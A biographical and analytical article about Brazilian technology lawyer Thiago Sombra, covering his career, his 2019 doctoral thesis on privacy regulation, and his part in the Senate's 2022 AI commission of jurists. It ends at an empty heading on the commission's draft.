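# The career and work of Thiago Luís Santos Sombra, Brazilian technology lawyer and law professor

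## Legal education, public service and private practice

Thiago Luís Santos Sombra is a Brazilian lawyer and law professor in Brasília. He is a partner at Mattos Filho, one of Brazil's large business law firms, where he advises on technology, data protection and public law. He also teaches at the University of Brasília (Universidade de Brasília, UnB). He was one of the 18 members of a commission of jurists that the president of the Senate created in February 2022. The commission's draft became the basis of PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill. Most of his earlier career had little to do with AI. He trained in private law, worked for a judge and for the state of São Paulo, and turned to data protection from about 2015.

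### The courts, the state attorneys and the data protection law

Two courts in Brasília figure in Sombra's career. The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF) is Brazil's highest court, and its eleven justices decide whether laws comply with the constitution and hear appeals that raise constitutional questions. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) makes final decisions on other federal law, such as the Civil Code, and is responsible for ensuring that courts in every state interpret that law the same way. A dispute over a sales contract can therefore end at the STJ, while a dispute over whether a state tax violates the constitution goes to the STF. Some of Sombra's English-language profiles confuse the two courts' names.

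A state attorney (*procurador do Estado*) is a career public lawyer who represents one of Brazil's states in court and advises its government. Oliveira, a state attorney in Tocantins, describes the work as protecting public financial, environmental and cultural assets and keeping public policies within the law. State attorneys do not prosecute crimes, which is the job of a separate institution, the Ministério Público.

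Brazil's Congress passed the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), the country's general data protection law, in 2018. The law requires companies and public bodies to have a legal ground, such as the person's consent, for processing personal data. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the law and can fine companies.

### Education

Sombra took his law degree at Centro Universitário de Brasília, a private institution in the capital, and then a master's in private law at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). He also did postgraduate study in private law at the University of Camerino in Italy. His profile in Chambers, an international directory that ranks lawyers, lists all three without years. The master's and the Camerino course date from no later than the second half of 2016, when both appeared in his biography in the *Revista dos Estudantes de Direito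 da Universidade de Brasília*, a law journal edited by the university's undergraduates.

Sombra turned to technology after private law, which covers dealings between individuals and companies, such as contracts and debts. In *Direito à privacidade e proteção de dados no ciberespaço*, his doctoral thesis on privacy regulation, Sombra (2019) traces the project to a 2015 research stay at the London School of Economics (LSE), which he credits with revolutionising his way of thinking. In the acknowledgements he names the academics Andrew Murray, Orla Lynskey and Paul Bernal as influences from that period. He also mentions seminars at the Information Commissioner's Office and the Federal Trade Commission, the British and American regulators that deal with privacy.

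The nature of Sombra's stay at the LSE is less clear. In his thesis he calls it an *estágio*, a research placement, and the student journal describes him as a visiting researcher. His Chambers profile lists a "specialization in cyberlaw" there, which to a Brazilian reader suggests a taught postgraduate course. These are probably three descriptions of one stay, though he may also have taken a course.

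He submitted the thesis to UnB's law faculty, and its title page is dated March 2019. His supervisor was Ana Frazão, a professor of civil and commercial law who had sat on the council of Brazil's competition authority from 2012 to 2015. Sombra's profiles also list an undated postdoctoral fellowship on anti-corruption at the University of São Paulo (USP). If "postdoctoral" is accurate, the fellowship came after March 2019. The biographies that the student journal printed in 2016 and 2018 don't mention it.

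### Public posts and teaching

Before entering private practice, Sombra was a clerk at the STJ and a state attorney for São Paulo. Clerks at the STJ research cases and prepare draft decisions for the judges. According to the clearest account of this work, *Thiago Luís Santos Sombra*, a profile on the mergers and acquisitions website M&Community, he represented the state before both the STF and the STJ. The profiles do not make clear which post he held first. M&Community calls him "the State Attorney of São Paulo", which could lead English readers to think he headed the state attorneys' office. He was one of many attorneys in that office, whose head has the title *procurador-geral*.

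These biographies give no start or end date for either post. According to the student journal, he was a former state attorney and a practising lawyer by the second half of 2016. Sombra writes in his thesis that he worked on it during a transition of life and career, and he dates its first steps to 2015. He may have left the state's service in 2015 or 2016, but this is a guess, since he does not describe the transition.

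By 2016 he was also teaching private law at UnB, while still a doctoral student there. The journal's biographies give the rank of many of his colleagues, such as adjunct, associate, assistant or volunteer professor, but call Sombra only "professor of private law". The same wording appears in the *Revista dos Estudantes de Direito da Universidade de Brasília* in 2018. These pages therefore don't show when he started or whether he held a permanent chair, a temporary contract or some other post. He thanks his undergraduate students in his thesis, which confirms that he taught, and his directory profiles still describe him as a UnB law professor.

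He was director of the journal's consultative council for both issues. Formally, the student editors could publish an article only with the council's approval, and the council gave an opinion on each submission. Its members included Frazão and other UnB professors, and academics from Madrid, Siena and Glasgow. Sombra was thus in charge of outside review for a general law journal, whose 2016 issue covered topics ranging from football injuries to the history of civil marriage.

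### Two books on private law

Sombra's books from 2010 and 2011 belong to this earlier period. Both deal with the legal limits on one private party's power over another, not with technology.

*Eficácia dos Direitos Fundamentais nas Relações Privadas* (2010) concerns the effect of fundamental rights in relations between private parties. Rights such as equality, privacy and a fair hearing arose as protections against the state. The legal question is whether, and how, they also bind a company, an employer or a club. Suppose a private association expels a member without hearing his side. If a public authority had done this, he could invoke his constitutional right to a defence. Against the association, the answer depends on which theory a court accepts:

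- On the theory of direct effect, the member can rely on the constitution itself, and a judge can annul the expulsion even if no statute covers the case.
- On the theory of indirect effect, the constitution reaches private parties only through private law. Legislators write rights into statutes, and judges interpret open-ended terms such as "good faith" with those rights in mind.

Supporters of direct effect argue that private power can threaten a person's freedom as seriously as public power, and that statutes have gaps. Critics usually reply that both sides in a private dispute hold rights. An association, unlike a public authority, is free to choose its members, and if courts tested every private agreement against the constitution, people would have little room to arrange their own affairs. Few Brazilian scholars still hold that fundamental rights apply only against the state, and the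 current dispute is over how they apply between private parties. Sombra had already written about the subject in a 2004 book, whose subtitle identifies the contract as the meeting point of fundamental rights.

*Adimplemento Substancial e Cooperação do Credor* (2011) addresses a narrower problem in contract law, that of a debtor who has done almost everything the contract requires. Under the Civil Code of 2002, a breach entitles the creditor to end the contract and claim damages (Mendes, 2014). On a plain reading of this rule, if a buyer pays 34 of 36 instalments on a machine and then misses the last two, the seller can end the contract and take the machine back. Brazilian courts and scholars have softened the rule through the doctrine of substantial performance. When the unpaid part is small compared with what the buyer has already paid, the seller loses the right to end the contract but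 can still sue for the missing instalments.

The doctrine is hard to reconcile with the principle that parties must keep their agreements. A debtor who knows that the seller cannot take the machine back has less reason to make the final payments. It is also hard to say in advance how small the unpaid balance must be for the doctrine to apply. Its defenders answer that the seller has already received nearly the whole price and has a milder remedy for the rest.

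The second half of the title refers to a related idea, the creditor's duty to cooperate. Many Brazilian jurists now treat a contract as a process in which both sides must work towards performance, because the law requires good faith of both. On the older view, the creditor only had to wait for the debtor to perform. Under the duty to cooperate, a creditor who refuses access to the delivery site, for example, cannot fairly complain that the goods are late. Substantial performance and the duty to cooperate both restrict how a creditor may use rights that the contract appears to grant without limit.

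The question behind the 2010 book applies fairly directly to data protection, because a company that collects personal data is a private party and the person whose data it collects has a fundamental right to privacy.

### Practice at Mattos Filho

None of Sombra's published profiles gives the year he joined Mattos Filho. The best clue is an undated biography on the website of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *Thiago Luís Sombra, CIPP/E*, which describes him as both a partner at the firm and a PhD candidate. (CIPP/E is the association's certificate in European data protection law.) If the biography was accurate when written, he was a partner before he finished the doctorate in 2019. The student journal identifies him in 2016 and 2018 only as a lawyer, without a firm. Chambers counts eight years of technology rankings for him, which would go back to about 2018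 if they were consecutive, but rankings follow the lawyer rather than the firm, so they don't show when he joined.

He works from the firm's Brasília office. An undated news item in The Latin American Lawyer, *Mattos Filho boosts operations in Brasília with new office*, names six partners there. Most of them have one or two fields, but Sombra has five: compliance, data protection and cybersecurity, technology, administrative law, and infrastructure and energy.

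Much of the work on this list involves the same kind of case, in which a public authority investigates a company and may punish it. Public procurement was a natural starting point for a former state attorney, who moved from representing the government to advising businesses that contract with it. His M&A Community profile explicitly presents his work on tenders, concessions and state-owned companies as based on that experience. Legal 500, another directory, describes him in its entry on the firm's public law team as skilled at representing clients before regulatory agencies and Courts of Accounts, the bodies that audit public spending in Brazil. Anti-corruption work is a natural extension, because a suspicious tender can lead to a bribery investigation as well as an audit.

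In data protection enforcement, the ANPD can open an administrative proceeding against a company, which then defends itself before the authority and can challenge the outcome in court. A lawyer who knows administrative procedure from procurement cases can use much of that knowledge here. The same is true of investigations of digital platforms, which are often conducted by the ANPD or another regulator. In its entry on the firm's technology team, Legal 500 says that Sombra focuses on data compliance and frequently handles platform investigations.

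The same entry lists clients including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Starlink and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The team advised Meta in a proceeding that the ANPD opened over Meta AI, and it represented Amazon in a court challenge to an order from the telecommunications regulator. Legal 500's separate entry on data protection also lists a proceeding involving ByteDance. These are the firm's clients and cases, and the directory does not attribute any of them to Sombra personally. They are relevant to his later role in the Senate because several of these companies build or sell AI systems and so have a direct interest in what an AI law requires. This is a reason to read his views with his firm's practice in mind, but it is not evidence that he acted for a client on the commission.

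### Rankings and errors in the profiles

Chambers ranks lawyers in bands, with Band 1 the highest. In its 2025 Brazil guide, Chambers' *Mattos Filho* (2025) puts Sombra in Band 1 for data protection, Band 2 for technology and Band 4 for public law. The editors mention AI only in their comment on his technology work. For public law, they cite procurement, industrial plants and private railways. Chambers' global guide ranks him only in public law, also in Band 4. Chambers therefore ranks him higher in data protection, the field he entered last, than in public law, the field closest to his work as a state attorney.

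The rankings and short comments are the directory's own judgement of a lawyer's professional standing, but the biographies on the same pages are not. Chambers labels Sombra's biography "Provided by Thiago Sombra", and the career text in Legal 500's *Thiago Sombra* is almost identical. The two directories are therefore a single source for the details of his career, and any mistake in one is likely to appear in the other.

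The statement that Sombra was a "prosecutor for the State of São Paulo" mistranslates *procurador do Estado*, or state attorney. Some Brazilian prosecutors also have *procurador* in their title, but a state attorney handles the state's civil and administrative cases. The IAPP and M&A Community profiles both use the correct English term.

The shared text also describes him as an adviser to a judge in "Brazil's Federal Supreme Court (STJ)", which combines one court's name with another's initials. The correct court is the STJ. IAPP places the clerkship at the "Superior Court of Justice" and mentions the Supreme Court only in connection with his work as a state attorney. The difference matters when judging his background because STJ clerks work mainly on federal statutes, not constitutional cases.

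Both directories and the author biography in Chambers' *About Thiago Sombra* also describe him in the present tense as a member of the Senate's commission of jurists. The commission was temporary and delivered its final report in December 2022, so he is a former member.

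## The 2019 doctoral thesis on privacy regulation

Privacy laws rely heavily on consent, a person's agreement to the use of their data. In his doctoral thesis, Sombra argues that consent protects people poorly online and needs to be combined with accountability, the duty of whoever processes data to take protective measures, show that they work and answer for failures. He calls the resulting body of rules Lex Privacy. It is a hybrid, because states write some of the rules and companies and other private bodies write the rest. He wants its requirements to vary with the setting in which people's data are used.

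Ana Frazão, his supervisor, examined the thesis with Fabiano Hartman and Ana Cláudia Farranha, also of UnB. The outside examiners were Vinícius Borges of IMED, a private college in southern Brazil, and Eduardo Magrani, who had posts at two research institutions in Rio de Janeiro. Sombra thanks Borges and Magrani in his acknowledgements for helping his ideas mature.

He sets out to show that states acting alone are unlikely to protect privacy worldwide. The remedy he proposes depends on who is dealing with whom:

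- Between individuals and the state, he relies on accountability and transparency, with individuals and public authorities both keeping watch.
- Between private parties of equal strength, he relies on contracts with incentives and penalties.
- Between unequal private parties, such as a platform and its user, he adds compliance programmes and accountability to consent. The tools include codes of conduct, standard contract clauses and binding rules within a corporate group.

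The introduction also cites Brazil's 2016 household survey, which found internet use in 69.3% of the country's 69.3 million homes. The figures show how many Brazilians the subject concerns, but the case against consent depends on whether people understood what they had agreed to, which the figures don't show.

### Theories of internet regulation

Chapter 1 begins with writers who rejected state rule over the internet. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, declared cyberspace independent in 1996. The legal scholars David Johnson and David Post argued that territorial law could not govern a network without borders. Sombra links this position to self-regulation, in which companies or industries set and enforce their own rules, and thinks events refuted it. China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea blocked internet access on their territory, and laws such as the European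 Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now apply to companies abroad. The position also offered no solution to data theft or mass surveillance.

Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, agreed that borders mattered less online but thought regulation was still possible. He argued that technical design and contracts with internet providers also set rules for users. He called these rules *lex informatica*, by analogy with *lex mercatoria*, the law merchants made for themselves. Sombra treats *lex informatica* as the model for Lex Privacy.

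Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, developed the point about design. He identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, which online means code. A law against theft punishes people after they steal, but a locked door keeps them out, and code works like the door. The equivalent in data protection is privacy by design, which means building safeguards into a product from the start. For example, an app built without access to a phone's location cannot collect it, even if the app's owner wants to.

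Lessig drew the individual as a dot under pressure from all four constraints. Sombra objects that individuals also change the network, as Shawn Fanning did when he created the music-sharing service Napster. He finds that Lessig does not say which institution should regulate across borders. He also thinks Lessig relied too much on the experience of common-law countries and overlooked places like Brazil, where markets and technical design operate within legislation. This last criticism is fair, but it is also a problem for Sombra's own theory, which he builds on law that arises outside legislatures.

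He is closer to the "network communitarians", including Andrew Murray and Paul Bernal, whom he credits among his influences from his time at LSE. They see users, companies and states as points in a network that constantly influence one another. On this view, a regulator has to work with the community it regulates and draws its legitimacy from that community.

### Law made outside the state

Sombra takes his main theory from Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist. Teubner borrowed from Eugen Ehrlich, who had studied the "living law" of Bukovina, a province on the edge of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Living law means the rules people actually follow, which may differ from the state's code. Teubner argues that global law grows in a similar way, out of commercial and technical networks. Sombra's chief example is ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN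 governs through a network of contracts, and according to Teubner its dispute panels developed their own standards of fundamental rights instead of applying a national constitution.

Sombra also takes from Teubner the idea of *policontextualidade*, roughly "many contexts". Economics, technology and law each have their own way of reasoning, and none has authority over the others. He therefore wants regulators to leave room for rules that develop among the people and companies handling data.

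Sombra uses merchant law as the historical precedent for Lex Privacy. Merchants regulated trade through customs, contracts and codes of conduct, and punished offenders commercially. Critics say this was not law, because merchants had no territory and no monopoly on force. Sombra replies that they did have areas of dominance and effective sanctions, even if these did not look like a state's. He also says the two differ in purpose, because merchants made rules in their own interest, whereas Lex Privacy should counter the power of dominant companies.

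It is hard to see how it would do so when Sombra names contracts and digital platforms as its main instruments. He cites Google, Amazon and the online marketplace Mercado Livre as private rule-makers, and concedes that the economic power of large corporations is the weak point of Lex Privacy. He gives the favourable example of a prize that Brazil's National Council of Justice awarded Mercado Livre for settling disputes between users. This example does not easily apply to privacy, because a marketplace has good reason to settle a quarrel between a buyer and a seller quickly but would be judging itself in a complaint about its own use of data.

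A second objection, which also does not come from a published review, concerns the source of the rules' authority. Sombra says that Lex Privacy does not rest on power delegated by states, but he also says that private rules become binding through state validation, in which public authorities approve the codes, contracts and certificates that companies write. If a code binds only after approval, much of its force comes from the state. This objection does not undermine the practical proposal, but the proposal needs much less of Teubner's theory than the thesis uses.

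### Self-regulation, co-regulation and state regulation

Chapter 2 discusses four ways of regulating personal data. Under state regulation, a general law covers public and private bodies, and a public authority enforces it. Sombra thinks this model leaves too little room for private actors and responds badly when companies find ways around the rules. Sectoral regulation sets separate rules for particular industries. These rules can fit each industry well, but standards then differ between industries.

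Under self-regulation, companies write their own codes, policies and technical standards. One of Sombra's examples is the payment card industry's security standard. Private rules can change as fast as the technology, but companies often adopt them to delay or avoid legislation. These rules also do little about the gap in knowledge between a company and its users. He writes that self-regulation suffers from constant distrust when no public authority can impose sanctions.

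He prefers co-regulation, in which the state sets general rules and private bodies fill in the details. A multinational, for example, can draft binding rules for moving data among its subsidiaries and submit them to a regulator for approval. The company contributes its knowledge of how it uses data, and the state keeps the power to punish.

### Six regimes compared

Sombra tests these models on consent and on transfers of data abroad. For transfers, he distinguishes a geographical approach, which depends on whether the destination country's law gives enough protection, from an organisational approach, which holds the sender responsible wherever the data go. The table gives the main features of each regime as Sombra describes them.

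| Regime | Consent | Transfers abroad | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Federal Trade Commission, FTC) | Express for sensitive data and new purposes; unnecessary for uses that fit the context | Cooperation between different legal systems | FTC action against companies that break their own promises |
| APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic bloc | No prescribed form | Voluntary certification of companies | Private certifiers and national authorities |
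| Canada | General rule; may be implied for less sensitive data | Permitted, with the sender still responsible | Privacy commissioner |
| Australia | Needed for sensitive data and secondary purposes; express or implied | Recipient follows Australian principles, with exceptions for consent and equivalent foreign law | Information commissioner |
| European Union (GDPR) | One of six legal grounds; requires a clear affirmative act | Adequate protection in the destination country, approved safeguards or limited exceptions | National authorities; fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global turnover |
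| Brazil (LGPD) | One of ten legal grounds; stricter for sensitive data | Close to the European system | The national authority, ANPD |

Canadian law comes closest to what he wants. Suppose a Canadian shop sends customer records to a processing company in another country. The geographical approach would first ask whether that country protects data adequately. Under Canadian law, the shop can send the records without asking customers again, as long as the purpose stays the same. It must secure comparable protection, usually by contract, and it remains responsible if the processor fails.

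Sombra describes the Canadian model as giving companies more freedom in exchange for greater accountability and sanctions. The sanctions were weaker than this suggests, because in 2019 Canada's federal privacy commissioner could investigate a company and recommend changes but could not fine it under the law Sombra discusses. The Canadian model, which he prefers, is therefore good evidence for flexible transfers but much poorer evidence for strong enforcement.

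He is harshest on the European Union, which he accuses of imposing its own concepts on everyone else. He notes that it negotiated special arrangements with the United States while expecting other countries to adapt. He also sees a trace of the European coloniser in a clause that extends the GDPR to places where a member state's law applies under international law, which he takes to mean colonised countries. This is a misreading, since the GDPR's own example is a member state's diplomatic mission or consular post. His complaint about unequal treatment does not depend on this clause.

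Sombra calls the LGPD a legal transplant of the GDPR, which Brazil adopted partly to protect its trade with Europe. He would have preferred a law closer to the Canadian or Australian model. He also writes that, unlike the GDPR, the LGPD lacks exceptions allowing data transfers based on consent, a contract or the defence of legal claims, but Article 33 of the LGPD provides for all three.

The comparison has a wider problem, though this criticism again does not come from a published review. Sombra judges each regime by its openness to private rule-making, so regimes that give companies more room do better almost by definition. He describes what the laws require, but does not compare breaches, complaints or how well people in each country understand how their data is used. The category of co-regulation is also very broad, covering the FTC's enforcement of company promises, Canadian and Australian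 statutes, and to some extent the European law he criticises. The chapter shows that states and companies can share regulatory work in several ways, but not which way protects people best.

### Why consent is not enough

Sombra's case against consent begins with the gap between what companies and users know. A company knows what it collects and what it can infer, while the user usually sees a short request or a long policy. The user may also have little choice if refusing means losing an important service. Even informed consent can become outdated, because companies find new uses for the data and pass it to others.

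Sombra argues that the design of apps and platforms makes matters worse by prompting people to share. He draws on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the presentation of options affects choices. He also cites research that Alan Mislove presented at an FTC conference in 2018, which showed that advertisers could upload customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to a platform and target those people with advertisements. Someone who gives a shop a phone number for a delivery may not expect it to be used this way.

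Brazil has largely opted for stricter consent requirements. Under the LGPD, consent must be free, informed and unambiguous, and for sensitive data it must also be specific and prominent. Sombra expects this to backfire because companies have more reason to rely on another legal ground when consent is harder to obtain, and the person may then have no say at all.

He suggests an approach close to the FTC's. Companies would not need prior consent for uses that are a normal part of a transaction, that arise from an existing relationship or that the law requires. The law would rely more on accountability, transparency and privacy by design to protect people. He says these are more efficient than adding conditions to consent. That is plausible, but the comparison of laws in chapter 2 does not measure efficiency. He also somewhat overstates how far current law depends on consent, which is only one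 of ten grounds for processing data in the LGPD and was never required for much of the data that companies process lawfully.

Sombra gives a section of chapter 4 to the "internet of things", and internet-connected household devices are a useful test of this reasoning. A voice-operated speaker in a living room may pick up the speech of children and visitors, although only the person who installed it accepted the terms. A clearer consent form would not protect the visitor. An accountable manufacturer would have to assess that risk beforehand, limit what it keeps and be able to prove that it did so. Privacy by design, which Sombra describes in a chapter heading as accountability embedded in the architecture of data governance, could mean processing speech inside the device or deleting recordings by default. But visitors cannot inspect the speaker's software, so their protection depends on outside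 checks on the manufacturer.

### Who enforces accountability

Chapter 4 directly addresses who controls and supervises accountability in a section of little more than a page. The comparison in chapter 2 offers more detailed models, and Sombra particularly admires the FTC's. If a company breaks its published privacy policy, the FTC can treat this as an unfair or deceptive practice. The company may settle by accepting a binding order called a consent decree (the consent is the company's, not the user's). The FTC can thus enforce a rule that the company wrote for itself, but a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising very little.

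In the APEC system, a private certifier checks whether a company's policies meet common requirements, and public authorities can step in. IBM became the first American company to obtain certification, in 2013. Sombra names TRUSTe as the certifier for the United States. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had failed in more than 1,000 instances to carry out annual checks on companies displaying its privacy seals. The case did not specifically concern APEC certificates, but it shows how accountability can become a formality, with companies paying for a seal that users see while nobody may be checking their practices.

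The GDPR combines internal controls with heavy fines. Companies must be able to prove they obtained valid consent, and some must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors the company from within and deals with the authorities. Companies must also report data breaches within 72 hours, a deadline Sombra considers hard to meet when a breach affects several countries. Records and officers make inspection easier, but a company can have both and still misuse data. Fines give companies a reason to take these duties seriously, provided an authority has the staff and independence to investigate.

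Brazil did not yet have such an authority. Sombra explains that the president first vetoed the creation of the ANPD, and a provisional measure then placed it within the presidency without financial, administrative or budgetary autonomy. The LGPD was not due to take effect until August 2020. His criticism of the weak regulator is sound, but it also counts against his preference for co-regulation in Brazil at that time, because a system that lets companies make more of the rules needs a strong supervisor from the start.

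### Algorithms and AI

Sombra discusses AI only briefly in the thesis, and the term appears in none of the headings. In the introduction he lists AI and algorithms among the tools that let companies create wealth from personal data. Later he uses algorithms as an example of code that regulates behaviour. He addresses the subject most directly when discussing Teubner, saying that debate about the internet now involves questioning the "democracy of algorithms" and designing ways to hold them accountable. He cites the scholars Frank Pasquale and Solon Barocas for this point and connects it with access to the network, privacy and control over data. He does not develop it there into rules for AI systems.

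### Related books and research

Sombra also published a Portuguese book in 2019, *Fundamentos da Regulação da Privacidade e Proteção de Dados Pessoais*. Its title suggests that it is closely related to the thesis but does not show that it is a revised version. His English-language book, *Foundations of Technology and Data Protection Regulation*, is more clearly linked to the thesis. In a bookseller's description of the book, privacy is at a crossroads, where it must either obstruct innovation or adapt to a new economic reality. The thesis opens with the same image and much of the same wording, so the book probably draws on it.

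The thesis appears to have received no published reviews, but its main concern was common in Brazil at the time. *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (June 2019), published by Cetic.br, which compiles Brazil's internet statistics, described a new generation of data protection rules based on accountability. Like Sombra, it said that greater individual control was not enough and that everyone involved in processing data should bear responsibility. *A proteção de dados pessoais e seus desafios regulatórios* (2019), an article in the University of São Paulo's law journal, also examined the problems of consent. It drew on the collective dimension of privacy to supplement individual control, whereas Sombra concentrates on the duties of organisations that hold data.

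Later Brazilian work continued to address both halves of his subject. *Regulação e proteção de dados pessoais* (Bioni, 2022) is a book on the principle of accountability. Sombra had thanked Bruno Bioni in his acknowledgements, so the two were in contact by 2019. *Mecanismos regulatórios em matéria de privacidade e proteção de dados pessoais* (Moreira Filho, 2023) is a doctoral thesis on the move from state regulation to public-private models. The overlap in subject is not evidence that Sombra influenced either author.

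## The Senate AI commission and his recorded views on AI

In early 2022 the Brazilian Senate had three AI bills to consider: PL 5.051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. On 17 February its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, signed Act 4/2022, which created a commission of 18 jurists, including Sombra, to help draft a new bill that could replace all three.

PL 21/2020 had advanced furthest, since the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already passed it. Its author, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, came to the commission's opening meeting on 30 March. According to the Senate's minutes, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (Senado Federal, 2022), he said he had deliberately kept the bill to general principles and had wanted the law to encourage patents, university research and economic growth. The commission therefore had to decide how far to go beyond those principles.

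### Members and timetable

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the STJ, chaired the commission. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who assembles and presents the text. The other members, besides Sombra, were Ana Frazão, Bruno Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer, Wederson Siqueira, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Georges Abboud, Frederico D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente and Filipe Medon. Frazão had supervised Sombra's doctorate, and Sombra had thanked Bioni in his thesis. Wimmer worked at the data protection authority, the ANPD, and D'Almeida and Pinheiro were on the Senate's staff.

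The members organised their work around four themes:

- what AI is and how to classify it
- its economic and social effects, including risks
- rights and duties
- governance, oversight and accountability, including liability for harm

They held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, with 12 panels and about 60 guests. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June. The commission also received 102 written contributions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals, according to Cueva's written speech for the final meeting, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission originally had 120 days, and in July it received 120 more. It approved its report on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to the Senate on 6 December, the day of its last meeting.

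### Sombra's opening statement

At the opening meeting, Cueva asked each member to speak for about three minutes. Sombra began with the opportunities Brazil could still take and those it had already lost. As an example of a lost opportunity, he said it had been impossible to use AI for mass testing of the population during covid-19. He didn't say what the obstacle was. If it was a shortage of money, equipment or usable data, a new AI law would have done little to remove it.

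He then cited a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, as showing that AI could increase Brazil's GDP by up to 7% by about 2030. He gave no title, author or date for the study and did not explain what it measured. The figure most naturally means that the economy would be up to 7% larger than it would be without AI. It could also be an annual growth rate, but that would be a far stronger claim, since an economy growing by 7% a year almost doubles in a decade. At a hearing a month later, the industry confederation CNI cited an estimate by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add a little over 5% to Latin America's GDP by 2030, which is close to the first reading. Neither figure helps much in choosing between AI laws, because both concern the gains from using AI and not the effect of regulating it.

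In the rest of his statement, Sombra said that a machine largely reflects its creator's biases, and that the commission members' own convictions could likewise distort their work. He saw the members' varied backgrounds as one safeguard and the public hearings as another, since the hearings would keep members from considering only their own opinions.

This is a sensible argument for hearings, but it does not fully explain machine bias. Mendes had pointed out a few minutes earlier that recruitment systems can discriminate because they use biased historical data. A programmer with no prejudice can build a system that rejects women if it learns from the records of a company that rarely hired them. The commission consisted of jurists, so it was less varied than Sombra suggested when he called it multidisciplinary. Maranhão told the same meeting that the subject needed computer scientists, engineers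 and social scientists, and that the commission would hear from them at the hearings.

Sombra did not propose a specific rule or model of regulation that day. Maranhão, whose priorities were closest to his, accepted that the law should reduce risks but also wanted it to encourage public and private investment and cut bureaucracy. Other members focused more on protection. Medon wanted victims to receive full compensation and warned against a law that merely repeated international principles. He also opposed a single liability rule for all AI because it has so many uses. Valente asked whether some uses, such as facial recognition in policing, were dangerous enough to ban.

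The members also differed over self-regulation, a central subject of Sombra's thesis. Keller urged caution about encouraging it, saying that a code's existence does not show that anyone complies with it and that specialist literature advises against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake. Wimmer thought that legislation alone would not be enough and wanted room for self-regulation, co-regulation and codes of conduct. The two positions are compatible, since Keller accepted hybrid arrangements for some sectors and levels of risk. Sombra preferred co-regulation in his thesis, which puts him close to both, but he did not mention it in his statement.

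### The hearing on sectoral experience

On 29 April Sombra and Bioni moderated the fifth panel, which covered public security, public policy, industry, the digital transformation of companies and the protection of children. The speakers were Pedro Hartung of Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation; Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation Febraban; Gianna Sagazio of CNI; Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom, which represents technology companies; and Bruno Jorge of ABDI, an industrial development agency linked to the federal government.

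Three of the five thus spoke for business associations. The hearings' programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, also listed Mariah Rafaela Silva of Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, but she did not speak. Bioni noted that the panel had no public security specialist, and Aranha regretted that the topic had received so little attention. Sombra closed the session by praising the very different positions of business and civil society, although Hartung was the only speaker from civil society.

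Sombra's main contribution to the hearing, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), was to ask Gallindo and Jorge whether they already saw regulatory bottlenecks that the commission should deal with from the start. When Gallindo was unsure what he meant, Sombra explained that each agency has its own rules for its sector, and the new law would need a way to reconcile those rules with its own when they conflicted.

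For example, the health regulator, Anvisa, may already require one set of tests for software that helps doctors read scans, and an AI authority could then demand another. The company selling the software would face two sets of paperwork and possibly two penalties for one mistake. Yamaji had raised the danger of double punishment earlier in the session, on behalf of the banks, which answer to the Central Bank.

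Gallindo said that he saw no such conflict but that Brasscom had not studied the question. He wanted the existing agencies to take the lead, each examining AI within its own field, with an advisory council to coordinate them. Jorge replied that nobody had yet mapped the risks. He recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out a product under supervision before it settles the rules. He cited Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and telemedicine as examples of the innovation that sandboxes allow.

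The question was practical and suited a lawyer who defends companies before regulators, but it does not show which answer Sombra favoured. His response to Jorge's talk comparing China, the United States and the European Union was slightly more revealing. He said that the experience of China and the United States was a good benchmark for Brazil, and did not mention Europe. This fits the criticism of European data protection law in his thesis, but it was a single remark from a moderator thanking a speaker, so it is weak evidence of his views.

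Google and Meta, which Legal 500 lists among the clients of his firm's technology team, also had speakers at the hearings. According to the programme, Maranhão and Abboud moderated those panels.

### The final meetings

After the hearings, the commission divided into five subgroups on concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated them. In the transcript of the 1 December meeting (Senado Federal, *10ª*, 2022), Mendes says that the coordinators had the heaviest workload and produced several chapters of the draft. She also thanks seven other members, including Sombra, for participating very actively in the discussions and drafting.

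He therefore worked on the text, but it is not known which provisions he wrote or argued for. Mendes insisted that the report was collective and said the members had reached it unanimously. Cueva said on 6 December that they had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public, so most of the arguments that shaped the draft, including any that Sombra made, were made in private.

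Sombra spoke on 6 December. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records him comparing the process to that of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, the only other project he could remember that had gathered so many voices. He called the draft a very relevant starting point. He said it inevitably reflected some choices and Congress would need to discuss and change it, but it was mature work that put Brazil in a leading position worldwide. He also paid tribute to the foresight of Doneda, who had died since the previous meeting.

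He did not say which choices he meant or whether he disagreed with any of them. Cueva described the text as reflecting roughly the members' average opinion. Support for such a compromise is weak evidence of what any one member would have written alone.

### What the draft contained

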